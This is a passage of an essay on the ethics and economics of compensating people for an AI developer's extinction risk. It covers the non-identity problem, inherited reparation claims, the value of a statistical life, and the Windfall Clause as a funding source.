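None of this makes extinction less bad or gives a developer permission to risk it. A sailor who scrapes prehistoric paintings off a cave wall on an uninhabited island destroys something valuable, and a state may forbid this and fine the sailor even though no particular person is owed compensation. If Frick is right about humanity, or Parfit about future lives, governments have a further reason to prohibit reckless AI development. They could also take it into account when setting a fee like Trout's, which goes to the state and so doesn't require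 a victim. Counting the 10<sup>34</sup> expected missing lives might make that fee enormous, but it wouldn't increase the compensation the developer owes anyone.

The girl in Azerbaijan can make her claim without appealing to the unborn. She complains that the developer put her own life at risk without asking her, and death is one of the reasons Finneron-Burns accepts. The developer can't answer her by pointing out that nobody is wronged by not being born. She can't ask for more on behalf of a possible granddaughter, but she can mention her own wish to have one, which extinction would have frustrated along with everything else she wanted.

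## Whether people born after the danger were exposed to it

If humanity survives, the girl in Azerbaijan may have a granddaughter in 2080. Unlike people who never exist, the granddaughter could file a claim. Suppose the danger lasted from 2030 to 2040 and the risk of extinction, based on the evidence at the time, was 10%. The granddaughter might argue that the developer risked the whole human future, including her life.

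A developer can't defeat a claim just by pointing out that the claimant didn't exist when it acted. A builder who puts rotten beams into a school in 2030 wrongs a pupil who is injured when the roof falls in 2060. Some philosophers have argued that future people have no rights, because people who don't exist yet can't have anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* replies that they will have rights once they exist, and that people can already act against the interests on which those rights will depend. On this view, the pupil has a right in 2060 that the builder violates through what he did in 2030.

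The granddaughter's claim has two harder problems. An extinction between 2030 and 2040 could not have killed her, and if the developer had acted differently, she would almost certainly not have been born.

### A danger that could not reach her

The granddaughter was born forty years after the danger ended. If AI had wiped out humanity in 2035, she would never have been born, so the extinction would not have killed her. Given that she was born after the danger ended, the chance that it killed her is zero, however reckless the developer was.

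The girl was exposed to the danger and her granddaughter was not, even though the chance that AI killed the girl is also zero, given that she survived. Anyone who knew in 2030 only that the girl was alive would have had to give her a one-in-ten chance of being killed. That chance falls to zero only when one adds that humanity survived. The granddaughter's chance is zero as soon as one supposes that she exists, because her existence in 2080 already implies that humanity survived. So it is fair to count the zero chance against the granddaughter's claim but not the girl's, although this may look like hindsight. Similarly, a woman who crosses a rotten bridge has run a risk even if it holds, while a neighbour who moves to the village after the council has rebuilt the bridge has not.

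The granddaughter could instead say that the developer nearly prevented her from being born. That complaint depends on whether never existing is a loss to anyone. Even if it is, she hasn't suffered that loss, because she was born.

The boundary between the two groups can be awkward. A baby born in the last week of the danger was exposed for up to a week, while her cousin born a week later was not exposed at all, unless he already counted as a person in the womb. People may also declare the danger over too soon. If a forgotten copy of the system could still have killed everyone in 2085, the danger had not ended, and the granddaughter was exposed after all.

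### Other people would have been born

The European Union's Erasmus programme sends students to universities abroad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the European Commission has found that more than a million babies may have resulted from it. Most of them would very likely not exist if one of their parents had studied at home.

On a common view, a person's identity depends at least partly on the egg and sperm she came from. *What We Owe to Future People* (Finneron-Burns 2015) sets out Parfit's Time-Dependence Claim: if a person had not been conceived within a month of when he was, he would never have existed. Even going for a walk can change who is born. Powerful AI would change far more, because it would affect where people work, where they live and whom they meet. If the developer had waited until 2035 or never started, nearly everyone alive in 2080 would have been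 a different person. The granddaughter therefore can't say that the developer's recklessness left her worse off. This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit and Thomas Schwartz both described in the 1970s.

Parfit's best-known illustration is the Risky Policy. A community must choose between two energy policies, both safe for at least three centuries. One involves burying nuclear waste where there is no earthquake risk for the next few centuries. The community chooses it because it gives people a somewhat higher standard of living for a hundred years. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that gives thousands of people an incurable disease. They are all born after the release, feel nothing until the disease kills them at about forty, and have lives worth living.

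The policy seems plainly wrong, and the obvious reason is the harm to the people it kills. But under the other policy, centuries of living differently would have produced a different population, and those who die at forty under this one would never have been born.

The Risky Policy raises the non-identity problem without zero exposure, because the radiation kills people. Similarly, AI could have killed someone conceived in 2035, but she might not exist without it. Conversely, a couple might freeze an embryo in 2028 and have it implanted in 2045. Their daughter might have been born whatever the developer did, but AI could not have killed her, unless the embryo was already a person.

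### Risk to a position

In *Risking Future Generations*, Kumar (2018) argues that the Risky Policy wrongs the people who live with its dangers, even though they owe their existence to it. He thinks it would wrong them even if the earthquake never came, just as a speeding driver wrongs a parent and child even if she doesn't hit them.

Many philosophers would accept that the policy is wrong without wronging anyone in particular. Kumar thinks this concedes too much, because people normally give the duties they owe one another priority over other considerations. If they owe such duties only to the living, a government could reasonably put today's jobs ahead of the future climate, because its duties to future people would be of a weaker kind.

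His argument starts from Scanlon's contractualism, on which people must follow principles that no one could reasonably reject. Someone deciding how to act can't know the particular wishes of everyone she may affect, and expecting her to find out would be unreasonably demanding. She therefore has to consider *standpoints*, which are typical positions people can occupy, and the reasons anyone in them would have. A driver, for example, has to consider what pedestrians have reason to want, but she needn't know who they are.

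Kumar thinks risk is general in the same way. A man's risk of going bald before fifty is the share of men like him who do so, and "like him" has to refer to facts that somebody could know. Suppose a couple's doctors tell them to take a drug for six months before conceiving, because otherwise their child may have a mutation that can cause severe birth defects. They ignore the advice, and their daughter is healthy and turns out never to have carried the mutation. Kumar holds that they still put her at risk, because all they could know about her when they chose was that she would be a child conceived without the drug.

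The same reasoning applies to the people who will live near the buried waste. The community puts them at risk as people of the distant future, the only description it has of them. The risk did not depend on who they were, so it doesn't matter that the policy also determined who they would be. Each of them can still say that the community wronged her in particular, because she is in the position whose interests it ignored.

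One objection is that these people have lives worth living, so they have no reason to reject a principle that leads to their births. Kumar answers that anyone in their position has a reason to want not to die at forty, and that this reason doesn't depend on comparing dying at forty with never existing. People make comparisons only when they choose between principles, and then they ask whether another principle would place a lighter burden on whoever bears the most. A ban on the Risky Policy would slightly lower the living standards of people alive now, which is much easier to bear than losing half one's life.

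Parfit raised another objection with the example of a child whose life is shortened because his mother didn't wait before conceiving. Parfit said that if he were that child, he would not regret his existence and would waive any right his mother had breached. Kumar accepts that people can't wholly regret a decision to which they owe their lives, but he thinks they should judge it by how the people who made it treated the interests of whoever would come later. They can therefore blame those people, though less personally than usual, since nobody had them in particular in mind.

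This seems right about the waste. A man can consistently condemn the war that brought his parents together in a refugee camp, even though he would not exist without it. But he would normally condemn it for what it did to his parents, and Kumar needs people who can condemn a policy for what it did to *them*. The victims of the radiation can do this, because dying at forty is something bad that happens in their own lives.

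### Waste, collapse and extinction

Kumar's argument therefore requires that someone could be in a position to suffer the bad outcome. Later generations could be in that position if waste is buried, or if AI destroys much of civilization but leaves survivors who have children.

| Risk | If it comes true | Who occupies the later position | What she could object to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buried waste | Radiation kills people centuries later | Someone born near the site | Dying at about forty |
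| Collapse | AI kills most people and ruins farming and medicine | Someone born to the survivors | Hunger, disease and a short life |
| Extinction | AI kills everyone | Nobody | Nothing, since nobody is there |

A child born into the ruins would not have existed without the collapse, and Kumar's argument applies to her as it does to the victims of the radiation. It also applies to people born in 2080 if no collapse happens. In 2030 the developer could know only that there would probably be people in 2080 and that it might be condemning them to live in the ruins. By Kumar's argument, the developer wronged them by taking that risk without good enough reason, even though they grew up in comfort.

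Nobody is born after an extinction, so anyone alive in 2080 cannot be a victim of an extinction in 2035. This problem is deeper than a lack of evidence about who the people born later would be.

The total risk from AI may combine both kinds of disaster, such as a 7% chance of extinction and a 3% chance of a collapse with survivors, for a total of 10%. A person exposed to the danger could complain about the full 10%, but a person born in 2080 can complain only about the risk of collapse. People are alive in 2080 only if the collapse happened (3%) or nothing happened (90%), so the chance that someone living then was born after a collapse was 3 in 93, or about 3.2%.

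On Kumar's account, the developer wronged the granddaughter, provided that a collapse was a real possibility. It is less clear what she could ask for, because Kumar allows that what a wrongdoer owes may depend on whether the wrong did any harm. The strongest argument for paying her grandmother was that the developer used her safety without asking, as someone might use a neighbour's car. That argument doesn't apply to the granddaughter, who had not been born in 2035 and so had no safety to use. An explanation and an apology would suit her complaint better than a fee.

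### Extending the argument to extinction

Describing the position more broadly could extend Kumar's argument. The couple who refused the drug put their child at risk even though her genes had protected her all along. The granddaughter could likewise say that she was put at risk as a human being of the coming century, and that her late birth was luck.

Under the wider description, the risk is above zero. Suppose that eight billion people are alive during the danger period and that twelve billion more will be born in the rest of the century if humanity survives. With a 10% risk of extinction, the expected number of people who ever live in this period is 18.8 billion (the eight billion, plus 90% of the twelve), of whom 0.8 billion are expected to be killed. Someone known only to be one of these people would have about a 4% chance of being killed.

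But this figure is an average of 10% for the exposed people and zero for everyone else. The couple had no way of knowing whether their future child would carry the mutation, but the developer could easily tell exposed people from later-born people, since anyone can work out in 2030 that an extinction won't kill people born after it has failed to happen. Averaging the two groups hides this known difference. The same method would imply that a man who poisoned a well and cleaned it a year later endangered everyone who ever drank from it, even people who drank only after the cleaning.

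Floris (2026) offers a more promising starting point in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*. He thinks distant future people already have moral standing as "expected persons", meaning persons who are sufficiently likely to exist. He thinks people can respect those who don't exist yet, just as they can respect a dead woman's wishes.

In Floris's example, people alive today know that climate change will badly affect people living two thousand years from now, but they spend money on trivial benefits for themselves instead of helping them. A century later, another generation solves the problem, so the distant people never suffer from it. Floris argues that today's people still wronged them at the moment they made their choice. He thinks expected persons have less stringent rights than living ones, because being a person is more valuable than being expected to become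 one, but their rights can still override some rights of the living.

Applied to AI, this means a victim need not have been alive during the danger. In 2030 there was a 90% chance that people would exist in 2080, so those people already had a claim to consideration, and a developer that ignored them wronged them in 2030.

However, it is hard to say which of their rights the developer violated. In the climate example, the distant people might have had to live in a damaged world, and they have a right not to be put in that position. Extinction would only have prevented people from existing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it implausible that anyone has a right to existence as such. The victim is also hard to identify. The 90% is the probability that there will be people, and the chance that any particular possible woman will be one of them is minute. An expected person in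 2080 is therefore a place that someone may fill, not a particular individual, and extinction has done nothing to that place when the granddaughter fills it.

The granddaughter can complain only about the developer's attitude. Kumar says that choosing the Risky Policy shows "a morally defective attitude towards the value of persons in general", which damages the relationship between those who choose it and everyone else, including people born later. The same could be said of a company willing to risk ending humanity. A patient who discovers that her surgeon used to operate drunk, years before she met him, has good reason to distrust him and demand an explanation, but he owes her no money for those operations.

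### Claims taken over from exposed people

The granddaughter may have a stronger claim to compensation the developer owed her grandmother, if it owed any for a danger that never materialized. Philosophers have discussed such inherited claims mainly when writing about slavery and the seizure of native lands.

The descendants of American slaves would not exist if slavery had never happened, so they face the non-identity problem too. *The Inheritance-Based Claim to Reparations* argues that slavery therefore didn't harm them, but accepts that they may have inherited the slaves' own claims. *Historic Injustice, Group Membership and Harm to Individuals* (Herstein 2009) reports that descendants filed nine suits in five federal jurisdictions against companies with links to the slave trade. The trial court dismissed the claims because the descendants lacked standing, too much time had passed, and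 it considered the matter political. An appeals court upheld the dismissal.

The philosopher Janna Thompson points out that a claim based on inheritance can cover only possessions taken from an ancestor, or their value, and not the ancestor's murder, torture or humiliation. By the same reasoning, the granddaughter could not inherit a right to an apology for the way the developer treated her grandmother's life as expendable. She would have a better chance of inheriting a claim to a fee for the risk, since such a fee resembles unpaid wages.

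The philosophers George Sher and Bernard Boxill have proposed another route, which doesn't require the claim itself to be inherited. In Boxill's example, two slaves, Tom and Beulah, are freed without reparation and then have a daughter, Eulah. She can't complain about slavery, because she would not exist without it. But the government still owed her parents reparation after her conception, and because it didn't pay, she probably grew up poor and badly educated. She already existed during that failure, so the non-identity problem doesn't arise. Sher similarly argues that a child is probably worse off if nobody compensates his parent after he is conceived. If the child also receives nothing, the same argument applies to his own children.

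Boxill takes his idea of reparation from John Locke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Black Reparations*, Locke held that a wrongdoer must make good the damage he causes even to people who were not his immediate victims. A woman who grows up in poverty because someone murdered her father may have a claim against the murderer, but not against anyone else.

Cohen (2009), in *Compensation for Historic Injustices*, finds the argument convincing as far as it goes but adds that children can claim only the gains in welfare that the wrongdoer *unjustly denied* them. A parent who receives money may spend it on herself, so a child who misses out on it may have missed only a windfall. Winterbottom (2012), in *Corrective Justice, Harm, and Reparations for Historical Injustice*, replies that Cohen misreads the original argument, which does not include the claim that the wrongdoer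 violated a right of the child's. Boxill requires only that a wrong to the parent damaged the child. But Winterbottom agrees that neither Sher nor Boxill has done enough to show that the child is entitled to compensation, and he thinks the argument does need a wrong to the child as well.

### One family

Suppose the girl, Aysel, was born in 2015. In 2040, when the danger ends, the developer owes her $1,000 for putting her at risk but doesn't pay. The debt grows by 2% a year.

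| Year | What happens | Unpaid debt |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | The danger ends when Aysel is 25 | $1,000 |
| 2045 | Aysel has a son, Rashad | $1,104 |
| 2055 | Aysel can't afford to keep Rashad at a good school | $1,346 |
| 2080 | Rashad has a daughter, Nigar | $2,208 |
| 2085 | Aysel dies and leaves everything to Rashad | $2,438 |
| 2110 | Rashad dies and leaves everything to Nigar | $4,000 |

If the debt passes with the rest of the estate, Nigar can claim about $4,000 in 2110. She doesn't need to have been in danger, because the claim is for the danger to Aysel, and she doesn't need to show that the developer made her worse off by taking the risk.

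On Sher and Boxill's argument, Rashad has a claim of his own. He can't complain that the developer failed to pay in 2041, since with the $1,000 his mother might have moved to Baku, married someone else and never had him. But suppose she would have spent $500 on his schooling if she had received the $1,346 in 2055. He has then lost that schooling and whatever it would have brought him later. Under Cohen's restriction, it matters whether his mother owed him the schooling. If parents owe their children a decent education, the developer stopped her from giving him something he was entitled to. If she would have spent the $500 on taking him to the seaside, he probably missed only a windfall.

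Nigar's claim by this route is smaller because she can complain only about failures to pay after her own conception. If Rashad would have spent the same proportion of his $500 on her, she has lost less than $200. Sher accepts that such claims shrink as time passes.

Butt (2013), in *Inheriting rights to reparation*, thinks this underrates the wrong of refusing to pay. Suppose someone injures a woman and owes her £10,000 for five years of pain. On her deathbed she begs him to pay so that she can leave the money to her daughter, but he refuses. Butt argues that the daughter is entitled to the £10,000. One can say that she inherited the claim, or that the refusal harmed her by depriving her of the inheritance. Both lead to the same sum in this case.

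This answers the objection that Aysel might have spent the money long before she died. The developer could have paid her in 2040 or on any later day, including her last, and if it had paid her on her last day, the money would have gone to Rashad. Butt illustrates the point with a man who bets everything he has on the number 13 every birthday and always loses. If someone had paid him the compensation he was due, he would have lost it by now, but he is still entitled to it. Butt concludes that an unpaid debt of this kind can rise but can't fall. It rises if the lack of the money causes the victim further losses, as when an injured student has to give up a place at medical school because the person who injured her won't pay for her treatment.

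He admits that heirs and victims could abuse a rule that let them choose the most expensive moment. A man owed £10 could ask for the money every day to bet at 20 to 1, then claim the lost winnings once one of those bets would have won. Rashad also can't collect twice. If his mother had spent $500 on his schooling in 2055, that money would not have been in her estate in 2085, so he can't claim both the value of the schooling and the whole $2,438.

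The developer is in some ways a less obvious wrongdoer than Butt's. It may honestly have believed that it owed nothing, and Aysel, who had never heard of the developer, never asked for payment. Her ignorance doesn't cancel a debt, just as a worker is still owed wages he didn't know he had earned. If the developer made an honest mistake, its failure to pay is less blameworthy, but it would still have had the use of her money.

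For Nigar to collect, all of the following must hold:

1. The developer owed Aysel money for the risk, although she survived it unharmed.
2. The developer never paid, and Aysel never settled or gave up the claim. A fund that paid everyone alive in 2041 would have ended the matter.
3. The claim can outlive its owner, as a debt does and an apology probably doesn't.
4. Nigar is the heir. Butt would assume that an unpaid claim goes to whoever receives the rest of the estate, so if Aysel had left everything to her sister, Rashad and Nigar would have no inherited claim.
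5. Someone still has to pay. Butt thinks that a wrongdoer's heirs take on his debt if they inherit more than he owed, and the same could apply to a company that buys the developer. If the developer went bankrupt in 2050 and left nothing, there is nobody to sue.
6. The law still allows the claim seventy years later. Butt's point that the wrong continues every day might persuade a legislature to extend the time limit, but it doesn't oblige a court to ignore one.

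Under Sher and Boxill's argument, Nigar has to show that the developer was still failing to pay after her conception and that some of the money would have reached her. These requirements replace the third and fourth conditions.

### A claim as a member of a group

Herstein proposes a claim that doesn't depend on a family's debts. He argues that when belonging to a community is part of who someone is, harm to the community also harms her. Since this harm concerns her identity, the benefit of being alive doesn't cancel it, and the non-identity problem doesn't arise. The claim requires that the community still be suffering from the original wrong.

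A person born in 2080 might feel this kind of attachment to humanity, but an extinction that didn't happen leaves humanity with no lasting injury. It could leave a smaller group with one. If most of a village's young people left in the 2030s because they expected the world to end, the village might still be poor and half empty fifty years later. People born there could have a claim of Herstein's kind, based on the fear that emptied the village, but people born in 2080 in a village that nobody left could not.

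## How much would be owed, and whether the benefits of AI cancel it

A judge who decides that the girl in Azerbaijan should receive a fee for the risk must then set the amount. Governments price small risks of death whenever they ask whether a safer road is worth its cost. They use the *value of a statistical life*, which is the amount people accept for a small risk of death, divided by the size of that risk. If builders will work on a higher scaffold for an extra $1,000, and the height adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal fall, the value is $1,000 divided by 1/10,000, or $10 million. This figure only summarizes what the builders ask for small risks, and doesn't mean they have agreed to die for $10 million. American agencies routinely use about $10 million or more, according to the economist Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

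### Prices for rich and poor

Each person would be owed the $10 million multiplied by the probability of extinction. For a 0.01% risk, that is $1,000 a person, or $8 trillion for eight billion people. The total is about 7% of the world's annual output of roughly $120 trillion. For a 1% risk, each person would be owed $100,000, and the total would be $800 trillion, nearly seven years of world output.

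No company could pay $800 trillion. If a company worth $1 trillion handed over everything it had, each person would get $125, which would compensate them for a one in 80,000 risk. In practice, the people owed money would take over the company and still go mostly unpaid.

The $10 million is also an American figure. Output per person in the United States is about $85,000, so it equals about 118 years of income. Economists often adapt it to other countries by applying the same multiple to local income. In Azerbaijan, where output per person is about $7,500, the value of a statistical life would be about $880,000. For a 1% risk, the girl would get $8,800 and an American $100,000. Someone in a country with an output of $1,000 per person would get less than $1,200.

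| Risk of extinction | American price for everyone | Total | Price scaled to income (world average) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $8 trillion, or 7% of a year's output | $176 | $1.4 trillion, or just over 1% of a year's output |
| 1% | $100,000 | $800 trillion, or nearly seven years' output | $17,600 | $141 trillion, or about 14 months' output |

The developer could defend the scaled prices by saying that each person should get the fee they would have accepted, and that poorer people accept less because each dollar does more for them. Jones (2023) makes the related point in *The A.I. Dilemma* that people with very low consumption would be more willing to gamble with their lives for a much higher standard of living. But the girl would accept less because she is poor, not because her life matters less to her, so scaled prices would let the developer benefit from her poverty.

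The law professor Robert Cooter observes in *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses* (2003) that courts award more for the death of a high earner than of a low earner, whereas the Code of Hammurabi set the same damages for the death of any free man or woman. He prefers a fairly uniform standard but doesn't argue for it.

With most dangers, scaled prices also give companies a reason to put the danger where people are poor. A chemical firm would save money by moving its plant from Ohio to a country where lives are priced lower. A developer can't move an extinction risk this way, because it falls on everyone, so only the total owed affects what the developer does. A judge could therefore use the scaled prices to set the total and then divide it equally. For a 1% risk, everyone would get about $17,600. Americans would rightly complain that they would never have run the risk for so little.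 But they stood to lose the same thing as the girl, and equal payments seem the fairer way to share a sum that can't satisfy everybody.

### Losses that money cannot make up

Cooter starts from the point that no sum of money would leave loving parents indifferent between a dead child with the money and a living child without it. Some people can't compare money with such a loss. Others could, but think it would be wrong, like someone who would not sell an eye at any price. Yet the same parents decide every day how much to spend on keeping their children safe, because nobody can afford every precaution.

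Cooter uses people's everyday decisions about precautions to set damages. He starts from a formula that the American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1947, under which a person is careless if the burden of a precaution (*B*) is smaller than the loss (*L*) multiplied by the amount the precaution would have lowered the probability of that loss (*p*). When the two sides are equal, *B* = *p* × *L*, which Cooter rearranges as *L* = *B* / *p*. If a reasonable person would spend $100 to lower the probability of a fatal accident by one in 10,000, a court should award $1 million for the death.

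In Cooter's main example, a worker would pay $15,000 to avoid a chemical that raises his chance of dying from lung cancer from 1% to 2%. His employer accidentally exposes him to it. The worker then spends $1,000 on moving to a place with cleaner air and $2,000 on higher insurance premiums, and he suffers anxiety that he would have paid $5,000 to avoid. That leaves $7,000 of the $15,000, which Cooter calls the cost of pure risk. Cooter thinks the worker bears this cost even if he never learns of the exposure, since he would still have paid to avoid it.

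The girl is like a worker who never found out about the risk. Cooter's $7,000 measures what someone would have paid beforehand, not how his life went afterwards, so it doesn't answer Bowen's point that people want safety mainly as a means of staying unhurt. The figure supports charging a fee better than it supports calling exposure a harm. The comparison with the worker also suggests that her fee should be lower than an informed adult's. The builders who set the $10 million figure knew about the scaffold, so part of the money they asked for may have been for worry, which she never felt.

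Cooter doesn't think the method works for every risk. Money can make up for a small chance of an incompensable loss, but as the probability rises, people reach a point where they can no longer name a price. He remarks in passing that the risk of a war that destroys humanity "may not be worth any amount of money", and that nobody sues over it. He also notes that anyone who imposes a risk that high has usually done something worse than ordinary carelessness, for which courts can award punitive damages.

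### Where the price runs out

The model in Jones's 2023 paper can show roughly where that point lies. It scores well-being on a scale where death is 0 and the present life of an average American is 6. For a fairly cautious person, the score is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is her consumption as a multiple of what it is now. Doubling her consumption takes her from 6 to 6.5, and infinite wealth would take her only to 7. She will run a risk *p* in return for more money only if

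(1 − *p*) × (7 − 1/*c*) ≥ 6.

The table compares what she would need with the result of multiplying the risk by the value of life, as is done with the value of a statistical life. Jones takes a year of life to be worth about six times a year's consumption, so this method gives 6% more consumption for each percentage point of risk.

| Risk | Extra consumption for life, by multiplying | Extra consumption she would need |
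|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 46% |
| 10% | 60% | 200% |
| 20% | 120% | No amount is enough |

She would refuse any sum for a risk above about one in seven (14%). For someone more cautious, whose curve levels off sooner, the limit is about one in 13. But people whose well-being rises with the logarithm of their consumption have no limit, and would accept a 20% risk for about four and a half times their present consumption. Builders' wages can't show which curve is right for large risks, because builders don't take jobs with a 10% chance of death. The head of Anthropic's range of 10–25% therefore covers risks that some people would accept for a large sum and others would refuse at any price.

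Multiplying the risk by the value of a statistical life is reliable at 0.01%, which is about the size of the risks the method was based on. A 1% risk is a hundred times larger, but the method still gives a reasonable answer. At 20%, the resulting $2 million a person means very little.

Paying compensation only if the person survives changes the amount less. The sum has to be divided by the chance of survival, so compensation for a 1% risk rises from $100,000 to $101,010. For a 20% risk it rises by a quarter, from $2 million to $2.5 million, but the $2 million figure is itself the bigger problem. The right-hand column of the table already includes this adjustment, since the woman can spend the extra money only if she lives.

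Some people would refuse even a 1% risk at any price, perhaps because they think nobody has the right to sell their children's safety. A judge can't base the award on what they would accept, since a single refusal would make the debt infinite. Cooter would ask what a reasonable person would accept, so people who would have refused get the same fee as everyone else, even though it doesn't compensate them by their own standards.

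### What prevention was worth

The same prices can be used to judge whether a developer was careless. Suppose a company saved $2 billion by skipping a precaution. By Hand's formula, even at prices scaled to income, the company was careless if the precaution would have lowered the risk of extinction by more than about one in seven million. Most safety measures at an AI company would lower it by more than that, if they work at all.

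Jones (2025) estimates how much the United States should spend on reducing the risk. He assumes that AI will arrive regardless and will pose a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. He also assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. He gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. In 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, the best share averaged 8.1%. It was zero in a third of them, generally because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

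The 15.8% looks too high on Jones's own figures. Spending that share of an $85,000 income for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. If the risk is 1%, this removes a third of a percentage point, worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to count the safety gained from ten years of spending but the consumption lost in only one. If the risk were 10%, the same spending would remove about 3.3 percentage points, worth $330,000, which is well above the cost. So his case for heavy spending is good if the risk is as large as the head of Anthropic has said, but doubtful at 1%, unless spending reduces the risk more effectively than he assumes.

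Neither calculation counts the people who die of other causes while a developer takes precautions. A developer would say that they matter most.

### Whether survivors have already been paid

The developer can argue that its AI has already compensated the survivors by making them richer and healthier. It could cite Nick Bostrom, who introduced the girl in Azerbaijan with two colleagues and later wrote *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). That paper considers only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom thinks that building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone alive will die without better medicine.

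His simplest model compares two life expectancies. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. Building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once. The condition holds for any risk below about 97%. If better medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

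Gains in wealth justify much less. In the model from Jones's 2023 paper, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year it is used. People with the logarithmic curve would use it for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. The more cautious people in the table above would stop after four and a half years, accepting a 4% risk for a 57% rise. If the yearly risk were 2%, neither group would start. Jones finds that longer lives change this, because extinction also takes away years of life, and extra years don't lose value as quickly as extra money does. A developer that cured ageing would therefore have a much better reply to the survivors' claims than one that doubled their wages.

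Bostrom's calculation doesn't show that anyone consented to the risk. A patient decides whether to have an operation, but AI developers expose eight billion people to the risk without asking them. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, and he says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström, who is 58, has replied that he finds arguments for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is entitled to refuse the risk even if, as Bostrom's model implies, a man of his age has more to gain from haste than a student does.

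### Compared with what

Whether the AI left the girl better off depends on what would have happened otherwise. She could compare her life with what it would have been if nobody had built powerful AI, if the same developer had built it more slowly, or if a competitor had built it.

Bostrom's timing model shows how much this matters. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 20%, and each year of safety work removes a fifth of whatever remains. An average person can then expect:

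- 40 more years of life if nobody ever builds superintelligence
- 1,120 years if the developer launches it immediately
- about 1,169 years if the developer waits a little over three years, by which time the risk is just under 10%

In Bostrom's model, launching immediately gives the average person 1,080 more years of life than never launching, but 49 fewer than waiting. He advises moving quickly until the technology exists, then being ready to pause briefly before releasing it fully. A developer that rushed from there to full release can't rely on his paper to argue that AI's benefits cancel the compensation it owes.

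If the developer's wrong was its haste, the fair comparison is with developing superintelligence carefully, which would have taken three years longer. The developer can then take credit only for delivering the benefits three years sooner. Those years matter enormously to some people, since about one person in 13 would have died during the wait. An 88-year-old who lived to be cured because the developer hurried has been amply compensated. The girl would have received the same medicine three years later, so she owes most of her gain to superintelligence and very little to the rush, which doubled her risk.

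If the developer took every worthwhile precaution, its conduct can't be compared with a better course of action, so it can ask the claimant to compare her life with one without AI. All the benefits of AI then count in the developer's favour.

A developer that argues a competitor would have endangered the claimant anyway can't also take credit for the cures, because the competitor would have produced those too. On this comparison, the developer has neither harmed nor helped her much, but she can still claim a fee. Someone who borrows a neighbour's car without asking still owes a hire fee, even if someone else was about to take it.

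### Benefits nobody asked for

A man who owes his neighbour $500 can't settle the debt by painting her fence while she is out, unless she chooses to accept the work as payment. By this reasoning, the developer can't decide for the girl that better medicine makes up for what it took from her.

Unrequested benefits do sometimes count against what is owed. Suppose a driver skids off the road, breaks a farmer's $500 gate and flattens a rotten barn that the farmer was about to pay $2,000 to demolish. Few people would make the driver pay for the gate. The accident saved the farmer money he was certainly going to spend, and accepting the benefit cost him nothing. Good health is a similar benefit, since nearly everyone wants it.

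To reduce the compensation owed, a benefit must also be free. A baker who scalds a customer can't deduct the pleasure she has had from his bread, because she paid for it. AI companies sell most of what they provide to the public. If a claimant pays the market price for a new medicine, the company has already been paid for it, and the medicine doesn't also reduce the company's debt to her, except perhaps by the difference between what the medicine is worth to her and what she paid.

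The benefits also don't reach everyone who ran the risk. A man who died of a stroke halfway through the danger period never saw the cures AI produced, so benefits to other people don't cancel his heirs' claim. A clerk who lost her job to AI may have ended up worse off even though the average person gained.

If a careful developer gave the girl centuries of healthy life for free, her claim to another $17,600 would be hard to take seriously. If it instead sold her a better phone and a translation program, it would still owe her the full fee. In either case, the developer would still have to answer her complaint that nobody asked her, just as a surgeon who saves a stranger's life by operating on her while she is asleep has to explain himself when she wakes up.

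### The Windfall Clause

One possible source of money for a developer that owes trillions is the scheme proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019). AI companies would promise, before any of them is likely to become enormously rich, to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The share donated would rise with a company's profits as a proportion of world output, just as income tax rates rise with income.

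| Profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

In one example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next band and $464 billion on the rest. The total is about $488 billion, or $61 for each of eight billion people. If the price of risk is scaled to income, a few years of these payments would compensate people for a 0.01% risk of extinction, but compensating them for a 1% risk would take centuries.

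The payments would be large enough only if one company came to dominate the economy. With profits equal to half of today's world output, it would owe about $26 trillion a year, or roughly $3,300 a person, and could pay off $17,600 per person in under six years. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that companies would evade the promise, and think careful drafting can solve only part of this problem.

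They intend the money mainly for people who lose work to AI and for reducing inequality, though they also object to a future in which a few companies take the profits after humanity has "borne the risk". The clause doesn't measure that risk, since a careful company and a reckless one with equal profits would owe the same amount. It is therefore a poor way to set the debt, but it could be a useful way to fund it. It would pay out only if humanity survived, it needs no finding of fault, and it could send money abroad, which most taxes do not. The girl could be among the recipients. The payments would count as compensation only if the company said they were for the risk, and a judge could then deduct them from what it owed.

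### Four claimants

Suppose the evidence put the risk of extinction at 1%, and the developer skipped precautions worth taking and promised to pay if humanity survived. Dividing the scaled total equally gives each person about $17,800.

| Step | An adult who knew of the risk | A child who did not | Someone born twenty years after the danger | A never-existing person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did she run the risk? | Yes, on the evidence at the time | Yes, the same risk | No, an extinction could not have killed her | No, she was never alive to run it |
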